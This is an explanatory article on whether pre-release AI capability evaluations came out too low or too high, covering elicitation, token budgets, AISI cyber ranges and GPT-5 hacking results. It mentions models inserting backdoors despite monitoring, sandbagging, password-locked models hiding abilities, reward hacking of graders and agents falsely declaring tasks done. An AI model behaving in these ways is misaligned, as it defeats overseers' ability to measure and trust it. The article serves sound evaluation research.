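# Were AI capability tests before release too low or too high? What later evidence shows

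## What it means for a capability estimate to be too low or too high

A capability evaluation is a test of what an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do, such as write working software, break into a computer network or answer a medical question. Companies like OpenAI, Anthropic and Google evaluate their major models before releasing them, and often let outside groups run tests too. These evaluations produce a pre-release estimate, which is a score or judgement of the model's abilities made before the public can use it. The companies rely on these estimates to decide whether a model is safe to release, and governments and customers rely on them to guess what is coming.

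After a model's release, users discover tricks, attackers probe for weaknesses, researchers repeat the tests with better methods, and hospitals and software firms try the model on real work. This evidence sometimes shows that the model is more capable than first estimated, and sometimes less. Judging which takes care, because "what the model can do" covers at least two quantities, and the same early score can be too low for one and too high for the other.

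### How a pre-release evaluation works

*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an essay from the nonprofit AI safety group Redwood Research, divides a capability evaluation into four steps. Evaluators specify the harm they want to bound (the risk metric), build a proxy task that resembles the dangerous activity but is practical to run, push the model to do as well as it can on the proxy, and extrapolate from the proxy to the harm. In the essay's example, the harm is the number of backdoors (hidden weaknesses) that a model might slip into a company's code. The proxy is a set of programming problems in which the model tries to insert backdoors despite monitoring. A team of testers prompts the model towards the most promising attacks, and evaluators then use statistical methods to turn the results into a cautious estimate for real use.

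Tests of hacking ability often use capture-the-flag tasks. The evaluator hides a string of text inside a computer system, and the model proves it broke in by producing the string. A language model on its own only produces text, so the evaluator adds a scaffold, which is software that lets the model act in many steps by giving it tools, memory and instructions. A model working this way is called an agent. The evaluator also sets a token budget, which is the amount of text the model may read and write during one attempt, and decides how many attempts to allow. The score is usually the share of tasks solved.

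Each of these choices affects the score. Evaluators use the term "elicitation" for the work of getting a model to show what it can do. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists the usual techniques: prompts that encourage planning, access to a command line or the internet, picking the best of several answers, scaffolds, and groups of model copies that criticise one another. According to AISI, elicitation can improve performance as much as using five to twenty times the computation in training. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers describe AI capabilities, cites tests by the nonprofit METR in which changing the elicitation made much more difference than changing the model version.

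The evaluators or the developer then compare the result with a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the developer has committed to add safeguards or hold the model back. Developers publish the outcome in a system card, which reports a model's tests and safety decisions. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers two models, Astra and Sol, and has chapters on biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (roughly, the ability to speed up AI research). Each chapter groups the main evaluations under the threshold they inform, High or Critical. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), OpenAI rated both models Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry, but rated only Astra High for self-improvement.

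Testing and release can happen quickly. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) is an outside assessment of how far the model could assist biological misuse. The testers got access on 26 October, sent OpenAI preliminary findings four days later and delivered their final report on 13 November. OpenAI released the model on 17 November. An estimate from eighteen days of work is then judged against what users and attackers manage to do with the model over the following months.

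### Signed error

The size and direction of a mistake can go into one number:

signed error = pre-release estimate − value established later

A negative error means the estimate was too low, and a positive error means it was too high. The subtraction only makes sense if both values describe the same model and the same quantity. OpenAI put Astra and Sol on different sides of a threshold even though they share a version number and a system card, so a later result for one does not correct an early estimate for the other.

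"The same quantity" is harder to establish. *CT0* (2026), a paper on an AI model for cybersecurity, stresses that an agent's score can be interpreted only alongside its budget, because success rises with the number of attempts, tokens and turns allowed. Suppose a model has a 40% chance of solving each task in a test, and that its attempts are independent. One attempt per task yields a score of about 40%. If the evaluator allows four attempts and counts a task as solved when any of them succeeds, the expected score is 1 − 0.6⁴, or 87%. If all four have to succeed, it is 0.4⁴, which is under 3%. The model is the same in all three cases, so the large differences between these scores come from the number of attempts and the scoring rule, and are not errors in estimating its capability.

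Taken strictly, this would forbid any comparison between a low-budget early test and a high-budget later one. If a model scores 40% on a small budget and 55% on a larger one, the 40% can still be correct for the small budget. It becomes an error when someone offers it as an estimate of something wider, such as the most that a determined attacker could get out of the model. *Frontier Lag* makes the related point that a capability claim that doesn't describe the elicitation is a claim about one test set-up. Whether a score is too low or too high therefore depends on what people took it to measure.

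### Ceiling and delivered performance

People usually take a score to measure either a model's ceiling or its delivered performance. The ceiling is the best the model can do on a task when someone tries hard to make it succeed. Delivered performance is what people get from the model in ordinary use, judged by the standard of the real task. A government worried about cyberattacks wants to know the ceiling, because a capable attacker will try hard and may need to succeed only once. A hospital or software firm considering buying access cares mostly about delivered performance.

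In an invented example, a model scores 40% on a set of programming tasks before its release. Some months later, researchers retest it on the same tasks with a better scaffold and a larger token budget, and it solves 55%. Meanwhile, programmers use it for the kind of work the test is meant to represent and judge 25% of its output good enough to keep.

| What the 40% was meant to estimate | Value established later | Signed error |
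|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | 55% | −15 points |
| Delivered performance | 25% | +15 points |

Both rows are correct. Averaging them to zero and calling the test accurate would be a mistake, because the test missed both targets. The lower row also depends on an assumption about transfer, which is how well a test score carries over to the real task the test stands for. A test can measure performance on its own tasks exactly and still transfer badly.

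Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* how benchmarks, the large automatically graded test sets behind most estimates, can give scores that are too high or too low. Scores can overestimate delivered performance because models can be trained to do well on any task specified precisely enough to grade by machine, and real work is vaguer. For instance, always guessing raises a model's score on multiple-choice medical questions but makes it less helpful to doctors. Scores can also be too low, because an agent that could do a task may fail when it hits a rate limit or a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots, and because serious elicitation costs money.

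Kapoor and colleagues had an agent build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent succeeded with one avoidable human intervention. The experiment cost about $1,000, of which only $25 went on development and nearly all the rest on checking whether Apple had finished its review. Repeating such experiments hundreds of times would be unaffordable, so benchmarks use smaller budgets and simpler tasks, and their scores tend to understate the most that agents can do.

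A model's best and typical results differ even on easy questions with a single right answer. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google benchmark published in November, tested 18 models on 544 such questions, grouped in families of four close variants. One question asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Their scores rose to 100% when one success in four within a family was enough, and fell to an average of 85.8% when they had to answer every variant correctly on every try. Across all 18 models, the gap between those last two measures ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

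Kelly and colleagues call the two ends the capability ceiling and the reliability floor. The floor is similar to delivered performance, but it is measured on a test rather than in people's work. They also chose the questions partly because models had failed them. At least one of five earlier models had to answer each starting question wrong at least once in four tries, and the failure had to look absurd to a human. The 85.8% is therefore weak evidence about easy questions in general. The benchmark does show that "100%" and "85.8%" can both accurately describe the same models on the same questions.

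### Why a later success counts for more than a later failure

A capability ceiling is the highest score that any method within reach of a strong effort would produce, where a "method" is one combination of prompts, tools, scaffold and budget. Evaluators try some of these methods before release, and their estimate is the highest score they saw. If someone later beats that score with another method, the estimate was too low, but a failure to beat it doesn't show that the estimate was too high, because the evaluators did reach that score. So if every recorded success is genuine and luck plays no part, the signed error of a ceiling estimate is zero or negative.

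This is why evaluators treat many scores as lower bounds. AISI's *More compute, more capability* recommends plotting performance against the token budget. If the curve is still rising when the test stops, the ceiling is above the last point, and an agent that failed a long task may only have run out of tokens. A flat curve is better evidence of a limit, although it may rise again with a better scaffold. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model AISI tested levelled off within its usual budget. Extra computation helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code.

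Safety decisions need a reason to think that nobody will get much more out of the model than testers did, and a lower bound doesn't give one. Redwood Research treats elicitation as an attempt to provide an upper bound. A team of testers stands in for the attackers, and the bound holds if the team is at least as capable as they are. A hundred full-time contractors probably outmatch the likely pool of lone-wolf terrorists, but they do not outmatch everyone who will ever write a scaffold or a training method for the model, so the essay recommends repeating the evaluation as methods improve. The bound can also fail if the model holds back, either because it has picked up an aversion to harmful tasks or because it is underperforming on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

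Luck can make an estimate too high. One success shows that a model can do a task but, as Kapoor and colleagues point out, it may be very weak evidence of how a typical attempt would go. If evaluators run a noisy test ten times and publish the best result as the model's score, that score will on average be higher than the model would get on another run. A later, larger sample can then rightly lower the estimate.

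The other ways for a ceiling estimate to be too high all involve a success that should not have counted. Agents sometimes pass an automatic check without doing the task, which is called reward hacking, and a grader can mistakenly credit the model with a human helper's work. The model may have been trained on the questions, since test sets leak into training data, word for word or in close paraphrase. An agent with internet access may have found the answer to that particular problem online. In each case, correcting the estimate requires re-examining the original success, and new failures would at most be a reason to do so.

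A success can also be real but come from a different version of the model than the one released. Testers often work on versions that the public never gets. SecureBio tested several variants of Astra that had the same underlying model but different safeguards, including one without biological safeguards that OpenAI did not release. With the system's biological filters off, an early variant rarely refused requests on a test about evading screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused all of them. The update changed the model's refusals, not its ability, and every variant with full production safeguards had refused throughout. Still, a figure from the early variant would have been wrong for its replacement, and a developer can also change a model's abilities before launch.

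### A wrong score and a wrong decision

An error in a capability estimate does not always lead to a wrong decision. Suppose the developer of the invented model, with its estimate of 40% and ceiling of 55%, has promised extra safeguards for any model that can solve half the tasks. Relying on the estimate, the developer wrongly releases the model without them. If the threshold had been 70%, the same 15-point error would not have affected the decision. Even a very accurate estimate can lead to a wrong decision when the ceiling is close to the threshold, as when a model with a ceiling of 51% is estimated at 49% and the threshold is 50%.

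Developers can protect a decision from an error they expect by using a safety margin, which Redwood Research mentions as a way to allow for imperfect elicitation. With a margin of 15 points, the hypothetical developer would have acted on any score of 35% or more, so the flawed score of 40% would have led to the right decision. However, developers who use a margin will also apply safeguards to some harmless models that don't need them.

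Real thresholds are often described in words, so someone has to judge whether a set of scores amounts to, say, serious help for a novice who wants to make a weapon. That judgement can be wrong even if every score is accurate. Developers also make some decisions as a precaution. In 2025, several added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would give novices this kind of help. If a later trial found little benefit, it would not show that those developers had overestimated their models, because they had only said they did not know whether the models could help in this way.

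### The "evaluation gap"

The International AI Safety Report 2026 uses the term "evaluation gap" for the failure of tests before deployment to reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the real world. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, a guest post on the OECD's AI policy site, describes two possible causes, inflated test results and test conditions that differ materially from real ones. Inflated results make an estimate too high. Different conditions can make it too high if real work is messier than the test, or too low if real attackers are better equipped than the testers.

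The experts also describe errors in both directions. On practical usefulness, they mostly describe tests that overstate what models can do, while on dangerous abilities they also warn of models that do worse in an evaluation than elsewhere. The term "evaluation gap" therefore doesn't indicate whether a model is less useful or more dangerous than its scores suggested. Counting published examples won't settle the question on its own, because some kinds of error are much more likely to be written up than others.

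## The same models tested again with better methods and larger budgets

The cleanest way to check whether a capability score was too low is to retest the same model on the same tasks and change only the method. Two cases from before 2026 show how large the difference can be. In both, the models were already public, so the first scores were not strictly pre-release estimates, but a developer running the same tests before release would have got the same low scores.

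### One added sentence, then a set of tools

In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022), Kojima, Gu and colleagues tested text-davinci-002, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3, on arithmetic word problems in two ways. In one, they gave the model a question and took its answer. In the other, they began the model's reply with "Let's think step by step", let it write out its reasoning, and then fed the reasoning back with a request for the final answer. Accuracy was 17.7% with the first method and 78.7% with the second on a problem set called MultiArith, and 10.4% and 40.7% on GSM8K, a harder set.

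The model's 17.7% on MultiArith understated its ability by at least 61 points, since it scored 78.7% with the added sentence. It reached 93.0% when eight worked examples, with the reasoning written out, replaced that sentence. The model could already do multi-step arithmetic, but the plain test didn't let it write down the steps. The added sentence helped only on some kinds of problem, though. On two easier sets, where the problems don't need several steps of calculation, one score rose by about three points and the other fell by about three. On a test of common sense, the score fell by four.

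The second case concerns hacking. In April 2024 Meta published *CyberSecEval 2*, a set of security tests for language models, and concluded that the models of the day did poorly and were unlikely to disrupt cyber attack or defence. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for flaws in software, thought the tests were unrealistically hard because the model received a whole program and had to reply with a single string of text that would break it. It couldn't reason in writing, run the program or correct a near miss, whereas human researchers form a guess, test it and revise it.

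Glazunov and Brand had been working since mid-2023 on Project Naptime, a scaffold that lets a model browse the code, run Python scripts and watch the program in a debugger, and they now reran two groups of Meta's tests with it. An automatic check confirms any success. Each attempt could last up to 16 steps, and the model got up to 20 separate attempts. These are the results for OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, where 1.00 is a perfect score:

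| Set-up | Buffer overflow | Advanced memory corruption |
|---|---|---|
| Original paper | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Original prompt, rerun, 1 attempt | 0.02 | 0.32 |
| Original prompt, rerun, 20 attempts | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| Naptime, 1 attempt | 0.71 | 0.36 |
| Naptime, 20 attempts | 1.00 | 0.76 |

On the buffer overflow tests, most of the gain came from the tools. The model scored 0.20 with twenty blind guesses and 0.71 with one attempt using Naptime. The cause of the gain is less clear on the memory corruption tests, because the reruns in the table also used a more sensitive crash detector. That doubled the single-attempt score from 0.16 to 0.32 with no change in the prompt, and the tools gave a clear advantage only when the model had many attempts. Glazunov and Brand then noticed that some of the problems had an easy solution that the test's designers hadn't intended. With that loophole closed, the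 score dropped from 0.76 to 0.55, so the retest that exposed a low estimate had also initially produced one that was too high.

The new scores didn't overturn Meta's practical conclusion. Glazunov and Brand themselves thought that models needed substantial progress before they would matter to security researchers' daily work. Every test contains a flaw that the model can always reach in the same way, whereas much of the real job is working out where to look.

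Both fixes have since become routine. Developers now train models to reason at length before answering, using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. *EdgeBench* (2026) cites OpenAI's o1 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 as landmarks in this change. Evaluators commonly give agents a command line and Python. The targets have changed too. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), writing for Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, study models on flaws in real software, including flaws for which the vendor has released a patch that many users have not installed. One extra sentence in the prompt is unlikely to quadruple the score of a model trained to reason at length, but evaluators still have to decide how long to let it work.

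### What larger token budgets changed

AISI published its first results on this question, *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, with the security company Irregular in March 2026. Each organisation tested models released before and during November 2025 on some of its private hacking tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, each a round of acting and reading the result. Because a model can process only a limited amount of text at once, AISI used compaction, which condenses the older part of the record so the model can continue. Irregular used a similar method.

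Success rates kept rising with the token budget. Each doubling added about the same number of percentage points, whether from 2.5 to 5 million tokens or from 25 to 50 million. The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget went above 10 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have recorded those tasks as beyond the models' abilities.

The fullest study is *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, June 2026). It tested three generations of Anthropic models (Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three of OpenAI models (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4) on five benchmarks: TerminalBench (software tasks at a command line), SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real programs), FrontierMath (expert-level mathematics), Humanity's Last Exam (difficult questions from many academic fields) and HealthBench (medical conversations). Every model got ten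 attempts at each task. In five attempts it received feedback after each answer on how well it had done, and in the other five it received only a neutral acknowledgement. All attempts used the same simple scaffold. McFadyen and colleagues wanted to measure the effect of a bigger budget without clever tuning, so they describe their results as a lower bound.

| Benchmark | Typical published budget (tokens) | Budget tested | Average gain (points) |
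|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the two software benchmarks are small mostly because the comparison starts at a high token budget. The largest published tests of these skills already use millions of tokens, but others stop much earlier. When AISI raised the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens, performance on the two benchmarks rose by about 25%. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because it comes from twelve problems and the gain varied widely between models.

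Some of the gain also comes from the scoring rule. McFadyen and colleagues counted an attempt as successful if any answer in it was right, even if others were wrong. The score therefore cannot fall as the budget grows, even if the model finds a good answer and then abandons it, as happened on HealthBench. On Humanity's Last Exam, the larger budget added 15.5 points when the model was told whether each answer was correct, but only 8.3 when it was not. A person using a model for research has no source of such feedback. This objection is much weaker for hacking, because an attacker who gets into a system knows it.

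Scores on hacking tasks were also the furthest from levelling off as token budgets grew. McFadyen and colleagues used AISI's data on 71 capture-the-flag tasks for ten models released between April 2025 and April 2026. All ten were still improving at 50 million tokens, so even the high-budget scores underestimate the models' maximum performance.

### How AISI builds and scores a simulated attack

Capture-the-flag tasks are easy to grade, but they are poor models of a real intrusion. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) lists their shortcomings. Most use one operating system and a handful of machines that are all visible to one another. They contain few false trails and rarely include any monitoring. They are also scored pass or fail, so a model that nearly finishes gets the same score as one that never started.

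AISI therefore turned to cyber ranges, which are simulated networks. On the page for SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI*, the institute credits the security firm with designing and building the ranges in its published research. Ghanem said that AISI runs many virtual machines on dedicated servers so it can mix operating systems, put firewalls between parts of the network and plant clues in one place that help in another. The agent starts inside the network because the designers assume that someone has already broken in.

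The Last Ones range simulates a company network of about 20 machines in four separate sections. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the agent starts without credentials and has to find weaknesses, steal passwords, move from machine to machine and finally reach a protected database. AISI divides the route into 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones, and scores each run by how far the agent gets. A second range, with seven steps, simulates an industrial control system.

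AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports tests of seven models from August 2024 to February 2026 on these ranges. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59% and required no special skill from the operator. The 59% appears to be a relative gain. Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8 steps of The Last Ones at 10 million tokens. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps in runs of up to 100 million tokens, an increase of about six steps out of 32, or 19 percentage points. On the industrial range, the best models averaged fewer than two of the seven steps.

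Counting steps somewhat overstates the models' progress, because the later steps take longer. The best single run in the study completed 22 of the 32 steps, but AISI estimated that these would take a human expert only about six of the 14 hours needed for the whole range. (It has since raised the total to 20 hours.) The networks also have no active defenders, and the agent faces no penalty for setting off alarms. A larger budget gives a better estimate of the most a model can do on the range, but doesn't show how it would perform against a defended network.

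### One task at three budgets

The Last Ones also shows how an attempt can count as a failure because the budget ran out. No model that AISI tested could complete it on a budget below 30 million tokens. A hypothetical agent that needs 40 million tokens to reach the database would still be collecting passwords when a cap of 10 million ended the run. Under a cap of 30 million it would get deeper into the network, and under a cap of 100 million it would finish. If the evaluator only records whether the agent reached the end, the first two runs count as failures and the third as a pass, even though the agent's behaviour over the first 10 million tokens is identical in all three.

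Scoring by steps at least shows that an agent was making progress when the evaluator stopped it. On a capture-the-flag task, a run that was about to succeed gets the same score as a hopeless one. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives an example. For its estimates of progress over time, AISI caps each run at 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare new models with old ones, and it acknowledges that the cap makes models look weaker than they are. Under the cap, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt. It solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the cap.

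Time limits have the same effect. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), a study of TerminalBench, found that more than half of all failed runs had run out of time. The share was 68% with Anthropic's Claude Code as the scaffold and 18% with Google's Gemini CLI. With time limits up to 32 times as long, most of the difference between scaffolds disappeared, which suggests the weaker ones had mainly been slow.

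Many failures, however, happen because the agent stops before it reaches the token limit, so raising the limit doesn't help. In *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), agents had 5 million tokens to build a tool that could do a large task more cheaply than they could themselves. Some improved a great deal when the researchers removed the cap, and GPT-5.6 Sol more than doubled its score on one task. But 39 of the 60 original runs had ended because the agent declared the job done. One agent wrongly concluded that a workload of millions of items contained only 49, answered those, and stopped with nearly all its tokens unused. *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (2026) describes a related problem in long hacking tasks, where agents often judged the task impossible and tried to quit.

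### Why a fixed budget understates newer models more

Until late 2025, capping the token budget rarely lowered a model's test score by much. According to AISI and Irregular, many earlier models lost track of what they had done, recovered badly from mistakes and planned poorly over long stretches, so most of the extra tokens were wasted. Newer models can sustain long tasks. In McFadyen and colleagues' data on capture-the-flag tasks, newer models almost always gained more from each tenfold increase in tokens (the rank correlation between release order and gain was 0.94, where 1 is a perfect match). On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off first, while the later ones generally kept improving as the budget grew.

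Task length adds to the effect. AISI estimates that an agent needs thousands of tokens for work that takes a skilled person a minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's work. If a task needs 30 million tokens, a cap of 2.5 million makes a new model that could solve it fail, but doesn't change the result for an old model that could never solve it. A fixed cap therefore understates models' abilities more as they become able to do longer work.

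AISI has expressed the difference in time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that it can complete at a set success rate. AISI used a rate of 80% rather than the usual 50%. One recent model's horizon on hacking tasks was about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens and about four hours with 50 million. For the best models, the same increase raised the estimate from roughly two hours to 14. Progress also appears faster with the larger budget. The Decoder reported, from AISI's figures, that the horizon doubled every 67 to 91 days at the smaller budget and every 40 to 50 days at the larger one.

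The 14-hour figure is weak evidence because it is partly an extrapolation. The longest task in the suite takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. The pattern is also not uniform, since newer models did worse than their predecessors on 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite.

Other researchers have found limits to the gains from using more tokens. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) tested ten leading models and found that longer runs stopped helping after a point. But that study left out methods that compress the record of earlier work, and AISI's long runs depend on such a method. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) is harder to dismiss. In that study, agents had to train another model, and on the hardest benchmark about 14 million additional tokens led to one more solved problem, which could have been chance. The agents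 kept refining their initial strategy when they needed a different one. AISI itself cautions that its hacking results may not carry over to all software work.

### Who can afford the larger budget

If a model scores higher with a larger budget, the earlier score was too low for users who have that budget. But a capability threshold may concern users who don't, such as amateurs working alone, so the price of the extra tokens matters.

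Hacking tests with larger token budgets are still cheap to run. At 50 million tokens, AISI's runs cost about $10 on average and always less than $60, while Irregular's hardest tasks came close to $100. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a run of 100 million tokens on a simulated network cost roughly $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6. It cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, two models that anyone can download. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, but V4-Pro did not even match the weaker Sonnet 4.5. In a separate project, AISI had a model look for a way through a real misconfigured system, and it found a five-step attack for under £150 in tokens. Almost anyone could afford these runs, so the small-budget scores understated what almost anyone could do with the models.

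An attacker may need several attempts, so Irregular proposes measuring the cost per success, which is the total spent divided by the number of successes. In an AISI example, a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. If the longer run costs $10 and cost is proportional to tokens, each success costs $8 with short runs and $33 with long ones. An attacker trying to save money would therefore prefer many short attempts. But repeating short attempts only works on tasks that they sometimes solve. On a set of difficult tasks, AISI and Irregular found that the cost per success fell as the budget grew, then rose once the extra tokens were going into runs that had already gone wrong.

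Outside hacking tests, a task can cost more than some users would readily spend. Kapoor and colleagues cite an experiment in which Anthropic spent about $20,000 on having AI build a C compiler, a program that turns C code into instructions a computer can run. That is a small sum for a government but a large one for a lone amateur, so a low-budget test can underestimate what a government could do with a model and still be about right for an amateur.

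Amateurs also lack more than money. Someone has to choose the target and get the agent inside the network, and in AISI's ranges, both are already done. The studies didn't put novices in charge of the agents, so they are better evidence of the most the models can do than of whether the models meet a threshold that concerns novices.

A low-budget score misleads readers only if they take it as the most the model can do, and AISI states its cap of 2.5 million tokens. But readers often can't know the budget. Of the 61 published sources that McFadyen and colleagues checked for the benchmarks they used, 42 gave no token budget.

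### Has the gap shrunk since GPT-4?

AISI expects the gap between tested and available ability to widen. The opposing view is that it has shrunk, or at least held steady, since OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023. On this view, reinforcement learning is a form of elicitation, and developers now do it on a scale that no outside tester can match, so clever prompts and scaffolds add little. Testers who work hard on a scaffold tend to gain less than they would by waiting six months for the next model. Extra computation still helps, but perhaps only as much as six to twelve months of ordinary progress, and it is too expensive to be practical.

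AISI's own figures roughly match that estimate of the gain's size. Going from a two-hour horizon to a 14-hour one takes a little under three doublings. That is six to eight months of progress at 67 to 91 days per doubling, or about 13 months at AISI's older estimate of 4.7 months per doubling. But a run costs about $10, so the figures don't support the claim that the gain is impractical, at least for hacking.

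There is also direct evidence that repeated attempts now add less. McFadyen and colleagues compared spending a fixed budget on one long attempt with splitting it into ten shorter ones. Splitting it helped newer models less than older ones on all five main benchmarks, and on FrontierMath it made three of the newest models do worse. Testers therefore miss less than before by allowing only one attempt, although they miss more by cutting that attempt short, at least on hacking tasks.

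The case for a shrinking gap is strongest for work that a computer can grade, because developers can most easily train models on such work. For messier work, supporters suggest cautiously assuming that, with better elicitation, a model could do as well as it does on gradable tasks, and planning for that. Critics reply that nobody in 2022 could have listed the methods of 2025, and that people will have years to experiment with a model that testers had for weeks.

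Further training could still uncover a good deal. *The Elicitation Game* tested models trained to hide an ability until they received a password. On a programming task, prompting failed to recover the ability from the most resistant model, and only further training brought it out. Ordinary models don't have abilities hidden in this way, so the experiment can't show how much the usual tests miss. But AISI's token-budget studies used longer runs and repeated answers without further training, and anyone who downloads an open model such as GLM-5.2 can train it further. AISI also did no special elicitation on GLM-5.2, and says its result for that model is probably slightly too low.

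## Hacking ability that outside users found in GPT-5 and Claude in 2025

When AISI retests a model, it can keep the tasks the same, so any gain comes from the new method. Evidence from outside users is usually harder to compare with earlier tests, because security firms run the model inside their own software against their own targets, and spies don't publish their results. Two cases from 2025 still provide useful evidence. In one, a company reported that OpenAI's GPT-5 was much better at hacking than OpenAI's tests had suggested. In the other, a state-linked group used Anthropic's Claude to break into real organisations.

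### What OpenAI reported about GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the main reasoning model did about as well on hacking tests as o3, a model from April, and no model in the GPT-5 series met the company's threshold for High cyber risk.

OpenAI ran two sets of tests. The first contained more than 100 public capture-the-flag tasks at high-school, college and professional level. The model worked on a Linux computer with common hacking tools and made 16 attempts at each task, and OpenAI scored it on whether at least one attempt in a set of 12 succeeded. GPT-5 did not improve on the best earlier scores, which were o3's on the professional tasks and those of ChatGPT agent, released in July, on the college tasks.

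The second set had five simulated attacks on small networks. OpenAI rated four as light and one as medium in difficulty. GPT-5 made 30 attempts at each and never succeeded unaided. When OpenAI gave it a rough plan, it occasionally completed two of the light ones, slightly more often than o3.

Some of these results suggest that the tests didn't show everything the model could do. GPT-5's smaller "mini" version completed one attack twice without help, and with hints it became the first model to complete the medium one. OpenAI thought mini probably did better than the full model because the full model's runs were typically shorter. ChatGPT agent had failed at one attack in all 16 attempts in July, but in the new tests it succeeded once in 30. A model with a one-in-30 chance of success will fail 16 times in a row 58% of the time, so the July failures were weak evidence that the model couldn't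 do it. OpenAI cautioned that its capture-the-flag scores were probably lower bounds, because a better scaffold or more elicitation could raise them substantially.

The system card also included an outside assessment by the security company Pattern Labs (now Irregular) that ranked GPT-5 higher. Pattern Labs allowed the model 50 turns per task. GPT-5 solved 17 of 18 easy tasks, 8 of 14 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones. It solved several tasks that o3 had failed, and did better than o3 on those that both could solve. Pattern Labs still concluded that GPT-5 would give limited help to a moderately skilled attacker, because it couldn't do the hard tasks.

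### XBOW's results eight days later

XBOW sells automated penetration testing, which means attacking clients' systems, with permission, to find weaknesses. Its scaffold gives the model tools designed for language models and divides the work among agents that specialise in different kinds of flaw. A central coordinator decides what to try next. Until August 2025, XBOW's best results had come from a mix of Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini models. *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5’s Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance* (de Moor and Ziegler, 2025) reports the results of replacing that mix with GPT-5.

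| Measure | Sonnet and Gemini | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate on XBOW's internal tests | 55% | 79% |
| Median number of steps to a working attack | 24 | 17 |
| False alarms on one type of flaw (file reading) | 18% | 0% |
| Share of the other set-up's findings made in a single run | 23% | 70% |

XBOW also tried GPT-5 on real systems. The week before, at the Black Hat security conference, it had run its agent against live targets from HackerOne, a site where organisations invite hackers to look for flaws. When it repeated the run with GPT-5, the agent broke into nearly twice as many targets in the same time.

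If both percentages in the last row of the table come from the same two lists of flaws, GPT-5's list must be about three times as long as the old set-up's. For example, if the old set-up found 33 flaws, GPT-5 found 100, and 23 were on both lists, then GPT-5 found 70% of the old set-up's flaws and the old set-up found 23% of GPT-5's. But de Moor and Ziegler give no counts, and the lists may combine several runs, in which case the ratio would be different. The percentages also reflect both skill and consistency. An agent that could find every flaw, but found each one only half the time, would score about 50% in a single run. GPT-5 still missed 30% of what the older models had found, so it did not fully replace them.

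XBOW has a commercial interest in these results because they suggest that a model works much better inside its product than on its own, and it has continued to sell on that basis. In June 2026, after tests that also covered Anthropic's Mythos, XBOW's *The Most Efficient Vulnerability Discovery Model We’ve Ever Tested* (2026) announced that GPT-5.5 was now part of its platform. The 2025 post doesn't give the number of live targets, and the internal tests are XBOW's own. De Moor and Ziegler also report that, on one common type of website flaw, XBOW's automatic checker sometimes confirmed attacks by GPT-5 that had not worked. But a few false successes probably don't explain gains as large as the jump from 55% to 79% and the near doubling on live targets.

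### The score, the ranking and the decision

The 24-point gap between 55% and 79% doesn't measure OpenAI's error, because both scores are XBOW's and the 55% belongs to other companies' models run in the same scaffold. Project Naptime, by contrast, changed the scaffold while keeping the same model. To find out how much its scaffold added to GPT-5, XBOW would have had to run GPT-5 on the same tasks with a plain set-up like OpenAI's, and it reported no such comparison. De Moor and Ziegler say that the model performed as expected in isolation and that they don't dispute OpenAI's assessment.

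OpenAI's scores may therefore be correct for the tests it ran, but they almost certainly underestimated GPT-5's maximum hacking ability, since a smaller version of the model beat it and OpenAI expected better elicitation to help. The size of the error is unknown because nobody in this episode reran OpenAI's tasks with a stronger method.

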